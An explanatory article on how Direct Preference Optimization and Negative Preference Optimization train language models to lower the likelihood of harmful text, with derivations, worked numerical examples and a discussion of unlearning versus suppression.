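# Direct Preference Optimization and Negative Preference Optimization for steering language models away from harmful text

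## How a language model scores text and how it is trained away from harmful text

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) are methods of further training a language model so that it becomes less likely to write certain texts. A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. It acquires most of its abilities from very large collections of human writing, which include private data and instructions for doing harm. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a general way to fit a model to human preferences. DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. In safety training, the preferred response is typically a refusal and the dispreferred response a harmful answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) dropped the preferred response in *Negative Preference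 Optimization*, so NPO needs only examples of the unwanted text. They proposed it for unlearning, the attempt to make a model lose something it learned in training.

### Probability, token by token

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities sum to one. To produce text, a program picks a token (either at random in proportion to the probabilities or the most likely one), appends it, and runs the model again.

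The same numbers give a score to any text, including text the model did not write. As Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

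Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Log-probabilities add because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. They are also much easier to handle than probabilities, which become tiny for long responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ and a log-probability of −69.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

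Suppose someone asks a model how to open a lock without the key, and one possible continuation is "Insert the wrench", with each word counted as one token. The table gives invented probabilities for these words before and after safety training that changed only the first word's probability.

| Token | Probability before | Log-probability before | Probability after | Log-probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
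| Insert | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| wrench | 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| Whole continuation | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |

With random sampling, the continuation used to appear once in a hundred answers and now appears once in ten thousand. A service that receives the question a million times would still produce it about a hundred times.

### Measuring change against a reference model

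A raw log-probability is hard to interpret, since long responses score low whatever they contain. DPO and NPO therefore compare the model in training with a reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before that training began. The log-ratio is the difference between the two scores:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

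A log-ratio of zero means no change, and a negative one means that the response has become less likely. In the lock example, the log-ratio is −9.2 − (−4.6) = −4.6 nats, a hundredfold drop in probability. All of that drop comes from the first word. If a user supplies "Insert" as the start of the answer, the remaining two words have the same joint probability as before, 0.05. A response can therefore have a strongly negative log-ratio even when most of its words are as likely as before, given the words that precede them.

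The log-ratio concerns one response. To measure how far a whole distribution has moved, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the model in training:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and the order of the two models matters. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the split to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If training reduces the harmful answer's probability to zero, the divergence is still only 0.69 nats. By contrast, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024)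 points out, the divergence becomes infinite when the model in training gives any probability to text that has zero probability under the reference model. A penalty on the divergence therefore leaves considerable room for dropping a harmful answer, and much less for writing things the reference model would never have written.

One more function appears in both methods. The logistic function, or sigmoid, turns any number into a number between 0 and 1:

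$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at $t = 0$, about 0.88 at $t = 2$ and about 0.12 at $t = -2$. It flattens at both ends, so moving $t$ from 5 to 10 hardly changes its value. The DPO and NPO losses both apply it to log-ratios.

### The training that comes first

The first stage is pretraining, which adjusts the weights so that a huge body of text receives as high a log-probability as possible. It does this by gradient descent: a program works out how the prediction error (the negative log-probability of the text) would respond to a small change in each weight, moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. Supervised fine-tuning continues the procedure on demonstrations, meaning prompts with good responses attached. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes third. People compare pairs of responses, and a second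 network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ such that $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ matches the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

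The second term is the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets the penalty's strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that a larger beta holds the model nearer its starting point, which leaves the optimizer less room to increase the reward. In practice, training subtracts beta times the log-ratio from the score of each response the model writes.

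Current training recipes have more stages than this. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process. The models in his fully open example, the Tülu 3 family, are trained on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The preference stage uses DPO, with no separate reward model.

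### Refusing and forgetting

If a model answers the lock question too well, a developer might want it to decline or change the subject, or to behave like a model that never read about lock-picking. These goals are quite different, but researchers have called both "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that this has done real damage, because a test of refusal is then taken as evidence of forgetting.

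They would keep the word for the second aim, which has an exact definition. Call the training data $D$. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence should go, and the retain set is everything else, the examples on which the model should stay as good as before. Now train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This is the retrained model, and it serves as the ideal. Unlearning is exact if its results are statistically indistinguishable from those of retraining, and approximate if some chosen measure of distance between the two stays below a stated tolerance. (The definition compares distributions of models because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give different weights.)

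Zhang and colleagues adopt the same ideal for NPO, while noting that retraining often takes too much compute to be practical. It is practical in artificial cases such as TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues that consists of biographies of 200 invented authors. A model is first fine-tuned on all the biographies and must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the rest of the training data should contain nothing about them, so the retrained model can be built by repeating the fine-tuning without the forgotten ones.

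Harmful knowledge fits this scheme badly. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that a developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses from a dataset before training, but cannot delete a general idea such as how to synthesize a toxic molecule, which a model may assemble from many harmless sources. Yoon and colleagues make a related point about bomb-making. Someone has to decide whether to forbid only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and a dataset can't settle that question. The retrained model may meet the definition and still answer a dangerous question, because the retain set contained enough information to work out the answer.

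A model can also do well on a forgetting test without behaving like the retrained model. If the test measures forgetting by counting correct answers, a model that refuses every question about the forget set gets a perfect score. The retrained model would instead guess, give a partly correct answer, or make something up.

DPO serves the first aim. Rafailov and colleagues present it as a way of selecting desired behavior from a model's wide knowledge, and their examples assume that the model keeps this knowledge. A coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes without writing them, and a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it half the time. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that non-disclosure is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. It is not enough when the protection must survive later changes to the model,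 as it must if a developer publishes the weights and anyone can train them further.

### Gradient ascent, suppression and erasure

The simplest way to push a text down is to run training backwards. Gradient ascent takes an example from the forget set, computes how the model's prediction error on it depends on each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that makes the error larger. This is the same as minimizing

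$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

which is just the average log-probability of the unwanted text. In the lock example it would go from −4.6 to −9.2 and keep falling.

As Zhang and colleagues explain, the reasoning is that gradient descent on the forget set helped put the knowledge in, so gradient ascent on the same set should approximately take it out. But training mixed the forget set with everything else, and each step began from weights shaped by all the earlier steps. Ascent begins from the final weights and does not retrace that path, so there is no particular reason to expect it to arrive at the retrained model. The loss also has no lower bound. The retrained model would still give the forgotten text some probability above zero, but nothing in the formula marks that level, and the log-probability can fall to −20, −100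 or further.

Developers usually add a second term to the loss to limit the damage. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes two common choices, both computed on the retain set. One is the ordinary prediction error, and the other is the KL divergence from the reference model. Either is multiplied by a number that sets its strength. NPO replaces the ascent loss itself with one whose gradient shrinks, to slow the rapid loss of general ability that Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

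Training with gradient ascent, DPO or NPO may erase knowledge from the weights or only suppress it, making the model unlikely to express it. All three losses depend only on the probabilities of particular responses, so any weights that make the unwanted responses unlikely enough will give a low loss. A model that has only stopped opening its answers with "Insert" can do as well on such a loss as one that has lost all its knowledge of locks.

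Researchers classify the methods differently. Ren and colleagues list gradient ascent and NPO as removal-intended because reversing training is meant to remove knowledge, though they also report findings that many such methods function like suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify both as suppression of output likelihood because neither is guaranteed to match a retrained model. These classifications are compatible, since the first is based on purpose and the second on guarantees, but only the guarantee bears on whether harmful knowledge remains in the model.

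In theory, a model can suppress a fact without erasing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) divides a model into a backbone, which builds internal representations of the text, and a decoder, which turns those representations into token probabilities. The decoder can become insensitive to a fact that the backbone still encodes, and the paper derives a lower bound on the remaining information that depends only on the backbone. Experiments are needed to determine whether DPO or NPO produces suppression without erasure.

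How much the difference between suppressing knowledge and erasing it matters depends on the attacker. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats suppression as adequate against an attacker who can only send ordinary prompts, but holds that only true forgetting, which leaves no trace in outputs or internal representations, would stop one who has the weights. A suppressed model and an erased one may at first answer the same questions with the same refusals or nonsense. They should differ when the attacker rewords the prompt, reads the activations (the values the network computes while producing an answer), or trains the model a little further to see whether the knowledge returns. The last test requires comparison with a retrained model, because any model will learn the material with enough training, and only an unusually fast return suggests that the knowledge was there all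 along.

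## How DPO changes the relative likelihood of two responses

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the RLHF objective leads to a loss that needs only a fixed set of preference pairs, with no reward model and no sampling. They solved for the best possible model for a given reward, then rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the model.

### The best model for a given reward

Suppose someone has already supplied a reward $r(x,y)$ for every response. RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward after the KL penalty, which is a single average over the model's own responses:

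$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the two terms merge into a single logarithm, with $\pi$ on top and $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ underneath. The expression underneath need not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum $Z(x)$, the partition function, makes it one:

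$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

We now need to minimize $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) - \log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, the reward, beta and the reference model. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi_r$.

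In the earlier example, a prompt has two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. If the refusal has a reward of 0.22 and the harmful answer has a reward of 0, then with beta at 0.1 the best model is $\exp(0.22/0.1)$, or about 9, times as likely to refuse as to give the harmful answer. It therefore refuses about nine times out of ten. With beta at 1, the same rewards raise the probability of refusal only to about 0.55. The harmful answer keeps a nonzero probability as long as the rewards are finite.

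The formula is impractical to compute directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

### From human choices to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

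In the example, the refusal's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a log-ratio of 0.59. Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives 0.059, and adding $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 0.161, gives the reward of 0.22. Any language model is therefore the best model for some reward, and its log-ratios determine that reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the part that comes from the response.

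The derivation also needs a rule that connects rewards to human choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

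A reward gap of 2 means that about 88% of choices go to the better response. Only the gap matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so when the expression for the reward goes into this formula, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate in one pass over each response. The DPO loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made:

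$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. The margin $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. RLHF fits its reward model with the same loss, and DPO replaces that model's score with the implicit reward. This replacement doesn't restrict which preferences or best models DPO can represent, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of such equivalent functions contains exactly one of the form $\beta$ times a log-ratio, provided the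 reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot fit every pattern of preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Each reward gap is then about 2, so the gap between A and C must be about 4, and people should prefer A to C 98% of the time. If they do so only 90% of the time, no set of scores fits, even though the majority preferences consistently rank A above B and B above C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of mismatch and shows that a larger network does not remove the error it causes.

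In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) also object that DPO still replaces preferences between pairs with scores for single responses, as RLHF does. They prove that the two methods share the same best model even when Bradley–Terry is false, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite, which they are not when the labels are unanimous.

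### The gradient and its weight

The loss on a single pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its slope with respect to $\beta\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The reference model drops out of the gradient because its weights do not move. This gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

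Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the bracket on the right produces a push toward the preferred response and away from the dispreferred one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the weight of the pair. It is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. (In the appendix of the DPO paper, the two responses appear in the wrong order inside this weight. The main text has it right.) With beta at 0.1, the loss and weight change with the margin as follows:

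| Margin (nats) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight is near 1 for a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly and near 0 for a pair that it ranks correctly by a large margin. The model and its reference are identical at the start of training, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, including pairs whose prompts the model would already have refused.

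Without the weight, the dispreferred half of the update would be plain gradient ascent. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without it can make the language model degenerate. But the weight fades slowly at the usual setting of beta. At a margin of 10 nats, the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of 22,000, yet the weight is still more than half its initial value. It also never reaches zero. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) states in a lemma that the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin stays negative throughout training, so a larger margin always lowers the loss on that pair.

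### Two routes to the same loss

The loss depends on the two responses only through the margin. The next table compares two possible results of training, starting from invented log-probabilities for a refusal and a harmful answer, again with beta at 0.1.

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −60 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Refusal gains 5 nats, harmful answer loses 5 | −35 | −65 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
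| Refusal loses 2 nats, harmful answer loses 12 | −42 | −72 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

A refusal that gains 5 nats becomes about 150 times as likely. One that loses 2 nats is only about a seventh as likely as before, and the probability that both responses lost has gone to text outside the pair. Researchers call a fall in the preferred response's probability, while the loss improves, likelihood displacement. The loss puts no condition on the text that gains. (A single long response carries very little probability in any case, so the practical effect depends on whether similar responses move along with it.)

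The loss can be low even when the harmful answer is still more likely than the refusal. If the starting values are swapped, the harmful answer begins at −40 and the refusal at −60. If the refusal then gains 5 nats and the harmful answer loses 5, the refusal ends at −55 and the harmful answer at −45. The margin is 10 and the loss is 0.313. Training has reduced the harmful answer's advantage by a factor of about 22,000, but the model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write it as the refusal.

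DPO improves what Wills and colleagues call contextual preference accuracy, which is the share of human choices for which training has raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. They show that a low loss guarantees a high accuracy, because the shortfall from the best attainable accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. For example, an excess loss of 0.02 allows a shortfall of at most 0.2. The guarantee covers relative shifts between responses, and Wills and colleagues caution that it does not establish that the model's own writing has improved.

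### How beta and the reference model restrain training

DPO has no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. How the constraint works is clearest when people disagree about which of two responses is better.

Suppose 100 people judge the same pair, and 80 of them choose the refusal. Each of those 80 labels pushes the margin up with weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and each of the other 20 pushes it down with weight $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The pushes balance when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.8$, since 80 × 0.2 equals 20 × 0.8. In general, if a share $p$ of the labels favors the preferred response, the loss is lowest at

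$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing forum posts. The best margins at those two settings are:

| Share of labels for the preferred response | Best margin, beta 0.1 | Best margin, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 69.1 | 13.8 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value |

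Where people are evenly split between two responses, the loss is lowest when the model keeps the reference model's odds. A higher beta makes the training push fade sooner, so the model settles closer to those odds. In the table, a fivefold increase in beta cuts each margin to a fifth. Lambert notes that DPO solves for the best model under one KL setting chosen in advance because, unlike reinforcement learning, it does not generate text during training.

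For small margins, the loss on one pair can also take the form of a push plus a penalty:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}$$

The squared term grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the regularization in DPO and related losses to this second-order term. For a beta of 0.1, the approximation is lowest at a margin of 20 nats, but the actual loss keeps falling beyond that point. The squared term is averaged over responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is averaged over the trained model's own responses. In an example with bell-shaped distributions, the paper shows that gradient descent on the squared term may not reduce the KL divergence.

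### Text outside the pairs

In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the responses the model generates during training. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset, so its loss has no term for probability that moves to other text.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove how much this can matter, using a case with three possible responses. In a simplified version, the reference model gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset compares only the first two, and people are evenly split between them. A model with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 has a margin of zero, which is the best possible value for this dataset. But it produces the third response 40% of the time, so its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. This is an idealization, because actual language models give every token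 at least a tiny probability. If the reference model gives the third response a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 4.9 nats, which is still large for a single choice among three answers.

Such behavior can occur even when training goes well. Song and colleagues assume that the implicit reward is nearly correct, on average, for the responses the reference model writes, yet some models that satisfy this assumption have an infinite KL divergence. With the same accuracy on the same responses, RLHF keeps the divergence below $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. More preference data of the same kind wouldn't help DPO. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lets the dataset grow without limit and finds that the solution can still be arbitrary on responses the dataset does not cover.

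A preference pair about opening a lock constrains the relative likelihood of one refusal and one harmful answer to one prompt. Any effect on a reworded question, or on a different harmful answer to the same question, comes from the network's shared weights. The developer may well want this effect, but the loss does not measure it.

### When every label points the same way

The loss reaches its minimum at a finite reward gap only when the labels disagree. If the share $p$ is exactly 1, nothing pushes the margin back down, and the best reward gap is infinite. Azar and colleagues point out that the best model then gives the dispreferred response a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta (which they write as $\tau$), so beta no longer controls how far the model should move.

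For the margin to grow without limit, the dispreferred response's probability must approach zero. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a refusal that starts with a log-probability of −40 nats can gain at most 40 nats. Any margin beyond that must come from a fall in the harmful answer's log-probability.

Small samples often produce unanimous judgments even when people disagree. If 80% of people would choose a response and three of them judge the pair, all three choose it about half the time. Ordinary DPO data record only one choice for each pair, so the judgment is always unanimous. In general-purpose data, similar pairs with opposite labels may make up for some of the missing disagreement, because one network has to fit them all. Safety data contain much less disagreement, because developers who want a model to refuse will typically label the refusal as preferred in every pair.

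Azar and colleagues tested this effect by training a model with just three possible outputs on one comparison for each pair: A over B, B over C, and A over C. They trained it for 18,000 steps at several values of beta, repeating each run ten times. DPO moved all the probability to A at every value. The experiment confirms the algebra, but the model had only three adjustable numbers, far fewer than a language model, and they leave tests at that scale to future work.

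They also explain why the same data may harm RLHF less. The ideal reward gap is infinite there too, but in practice the reward model underfits because developers regularize it, so its scores are finite. With a finite reward, the KL penalty can still constrain the policy, and beta still controls how strongly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

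$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats, and its loss pushes a margin of 10 back toward the reference model. If a model starts with two equally likely responses and everyone prefers the same one, IPO ends with a probability of 0.993 for that response at a beta of 0.1, and 0.62 at a beta of 1. DPO pushes the probability toward 1 in both cases. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this difference to IPO's squared loss, which discourages large margins in a way that the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not. Like DPO, however, IPO depends only on the margin, so in the example above it would treat a refusal that gains 5 nats the same as one that loses 2.

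Even an infinite margin between two responses doesn't mean that the model has erased the rejected one, because training can drive a whole answer's probability to zero by lowering the probability of its first word alone, as in the lock example.

### Early stopping and small learning rates

Training ends after a finite number of steps, so a loss without a finite minimum need not move the model far from its starting point. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its data too closely, limits the problem. Rafailov and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually to one millionth over the first 150 steps, and in a controlled test they measured low KL divergence and high reward.

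*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) makes this reply quantitative. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The paper assumes that updates become negligible once this falls below a tolerance, which represents gradient noise, learning rate decay and the finite length of training. With an invented tolerance of 0.001, training effectively stops at a margin of about 46 nats when beta is 0.1 and about 12 nats when beta is 0.5. When beta is 0.002 or less, the slope is too small from the start and the model never learns.

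So in practice unanimous labels lead to a finite margin, and beta regains some influence over it, but the margin can still be large. If one label in a hundred pointed the other way, the loss would be minimized at a margin of 46 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{20}$. The tolerance also depends on the optimizer. The experiments in that paper use plain gradient descent on small batches. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes and may therefore undo part of the fading.

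Measurements by Song and colleagues suggest that gentle training alone doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to its reference model. They trained two Pythia models with DPO to summarize forum posts, making one pass through the preference data. The KL divergence from the reference model averaged 44.9 nats for the 1.4-billion-weight model and 69.0 nats for the 2.8-billion-weight model. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the smaller model diverged by at least 0.8 nats per token on average.

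They then added an explicit KL penalty, computed on responses that the model wrote during training. The divergence fell to 27.1 and 49.0 nats, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred the resulting summaries more often than those from DPO alone. The version with the penalty also drifted less when they trained the larger model for five passes through the data.

Even an explicit penalty may be too weak. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that models trained with either RLHF or DPO can get worse as they drift from the reference model, and argues that KL regularization does not prevent this when the preference data cover too few of the possible responses. Beta alone is therefore a poor guide to how far a DPO-trained model has moved. To find out, a developer has to sample text from the trained model and measure the divergence on those samples.

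## How NPO lowers the likelihood of unwanted text

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO for cases where a developer wants a model to unlearn a text but has no replacement text to train it on.

### From a pair to a single text

Write $R_w$ for the log-ratio of the preferred response and $R_l$ for that of the dispreferred one. The DPO loss on a pair is then $-\log \sigma(\beta R_w - \beta R_l)$. Zhang and colleagues treat every example in the forget set as a dispreferred response, drop $R_w$, and multiply the result by $2/\beta$. If $r$ is the trained model's probability for the text divided by the reference model's, this gives

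$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The two forms are equal because $\sigma(-t) = 1/(1+e^t)$ and $e^{\beta \log r} = r^\beta$.

Dropping the preferred response from the DPO loss has the same effect as fixing its log-ratio at zero. NPO is therefore DPO against an imaginary response whose probability never changes. Nobody compared the unwanted text with such a response, so the argument from human choices that led to the DPO loss doesn't apply to NPO. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call dropping the preferred response heuristic in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*. NPO has to be justified by how its loss behaves in training.

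Since $r^\beta$ is always positive, the loss stays above zero and approaches zero only as the text's probability does. At a beta of 0.1 it starts at $(2/0.1)\log 2$, or 13.9, so training can reduce it by at most 13.9 per example. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound. NPO training still has no built-in stopping point, because any further fall in the text's probability lowers the loss a little, just as a wider margin always lowers the DPO loss on a single pair.

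Gradient ascent is the limiting case of NPO for small beta. To see this, subtract the starting value and write $R = \log r$. The loss on one example becomes

$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log \frac{1 + e^{\beta R}}{2}$$

When beta is close to zero, $e^{\beta R}$ is about $1 + \beta R$, the fraction is about $1 + \beta R/2$, and its logarithm is about $\beta R/2$. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ leaves $R$, the text's log-probability minus a constant. This differs from the gradient ascent loss only by that constant, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradients also agree as beta approaches zero.

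### Catastrophic collapse

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. The model's general ability soon dropped to zero. Its resemblance to the retrained model improved briefly, then fell as well, and it ended up writing gibberish. They attributed this catastrophic collapse to how quickly gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point.

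Gradient ascent doesn't slow down as a token becomes less likely, because it pushes hardest on tokens the model already rarely predicts. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score (a logit) for each token. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and this slope determines how hard training pushes on the logit. Ordinary training raises $p$ toward 1, so the push fades, but gradient ascent lowers $p$ toward zero, so the push grows until it levels off near 1. A token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99.

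Wang and colleagues describe the same fault differently. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, and they consider this division the main cause of excessive unlearning. The push on the logit stays bounded even though $1/p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, because the gradient of $p$ shrinks almost in proportion to $p$.

The model uses the same weights for all text, so the continuing push also changes its predictions on other text. Wang and colleagues measured this with the dot product of two gradients, one for the unlearning loss and one for the prediction error on some other text. A negative value means the next step will raise the error on that text. They applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, for about 60 steps to remove 5% of TOFU. The value for the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the value for the data the model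 should have kept showed a similar trend and scale. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40.

They then weighted each token's contribution to the update by a power of that token's probability, so that forgotten tokens stopped contributing. This made the harm to other text considerably smaller than the effect on the forget set. When they limited the extent of unlearning, even plain gradient ascent affected the forget set more than other text. The harm therefore seems to come more from failing to stop than from the direction of the first steps.

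### A push that fades

NPO supplies a brake of this kind. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[W\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta + 1}$$

With beta at 0.1, the weight changes as follows:

| Fall in the text's log-probability (nats) | NPO loss | NPO weight | Gradient ascent weight |
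|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 1 |

The factor of 2 in the loss makes the weight start at 1, as in gradient ascent. If the text becomes more likely than under the reference model, the weight rises above 1, up to a limit of 2. Beta sets how far the text's log-probability must fall before the weight becomes small. The weight reaches 0.24 after a fall of $2/\beta$ nats, which is 40 nats at a beta of 0.05 and 10 nats at 0.2.

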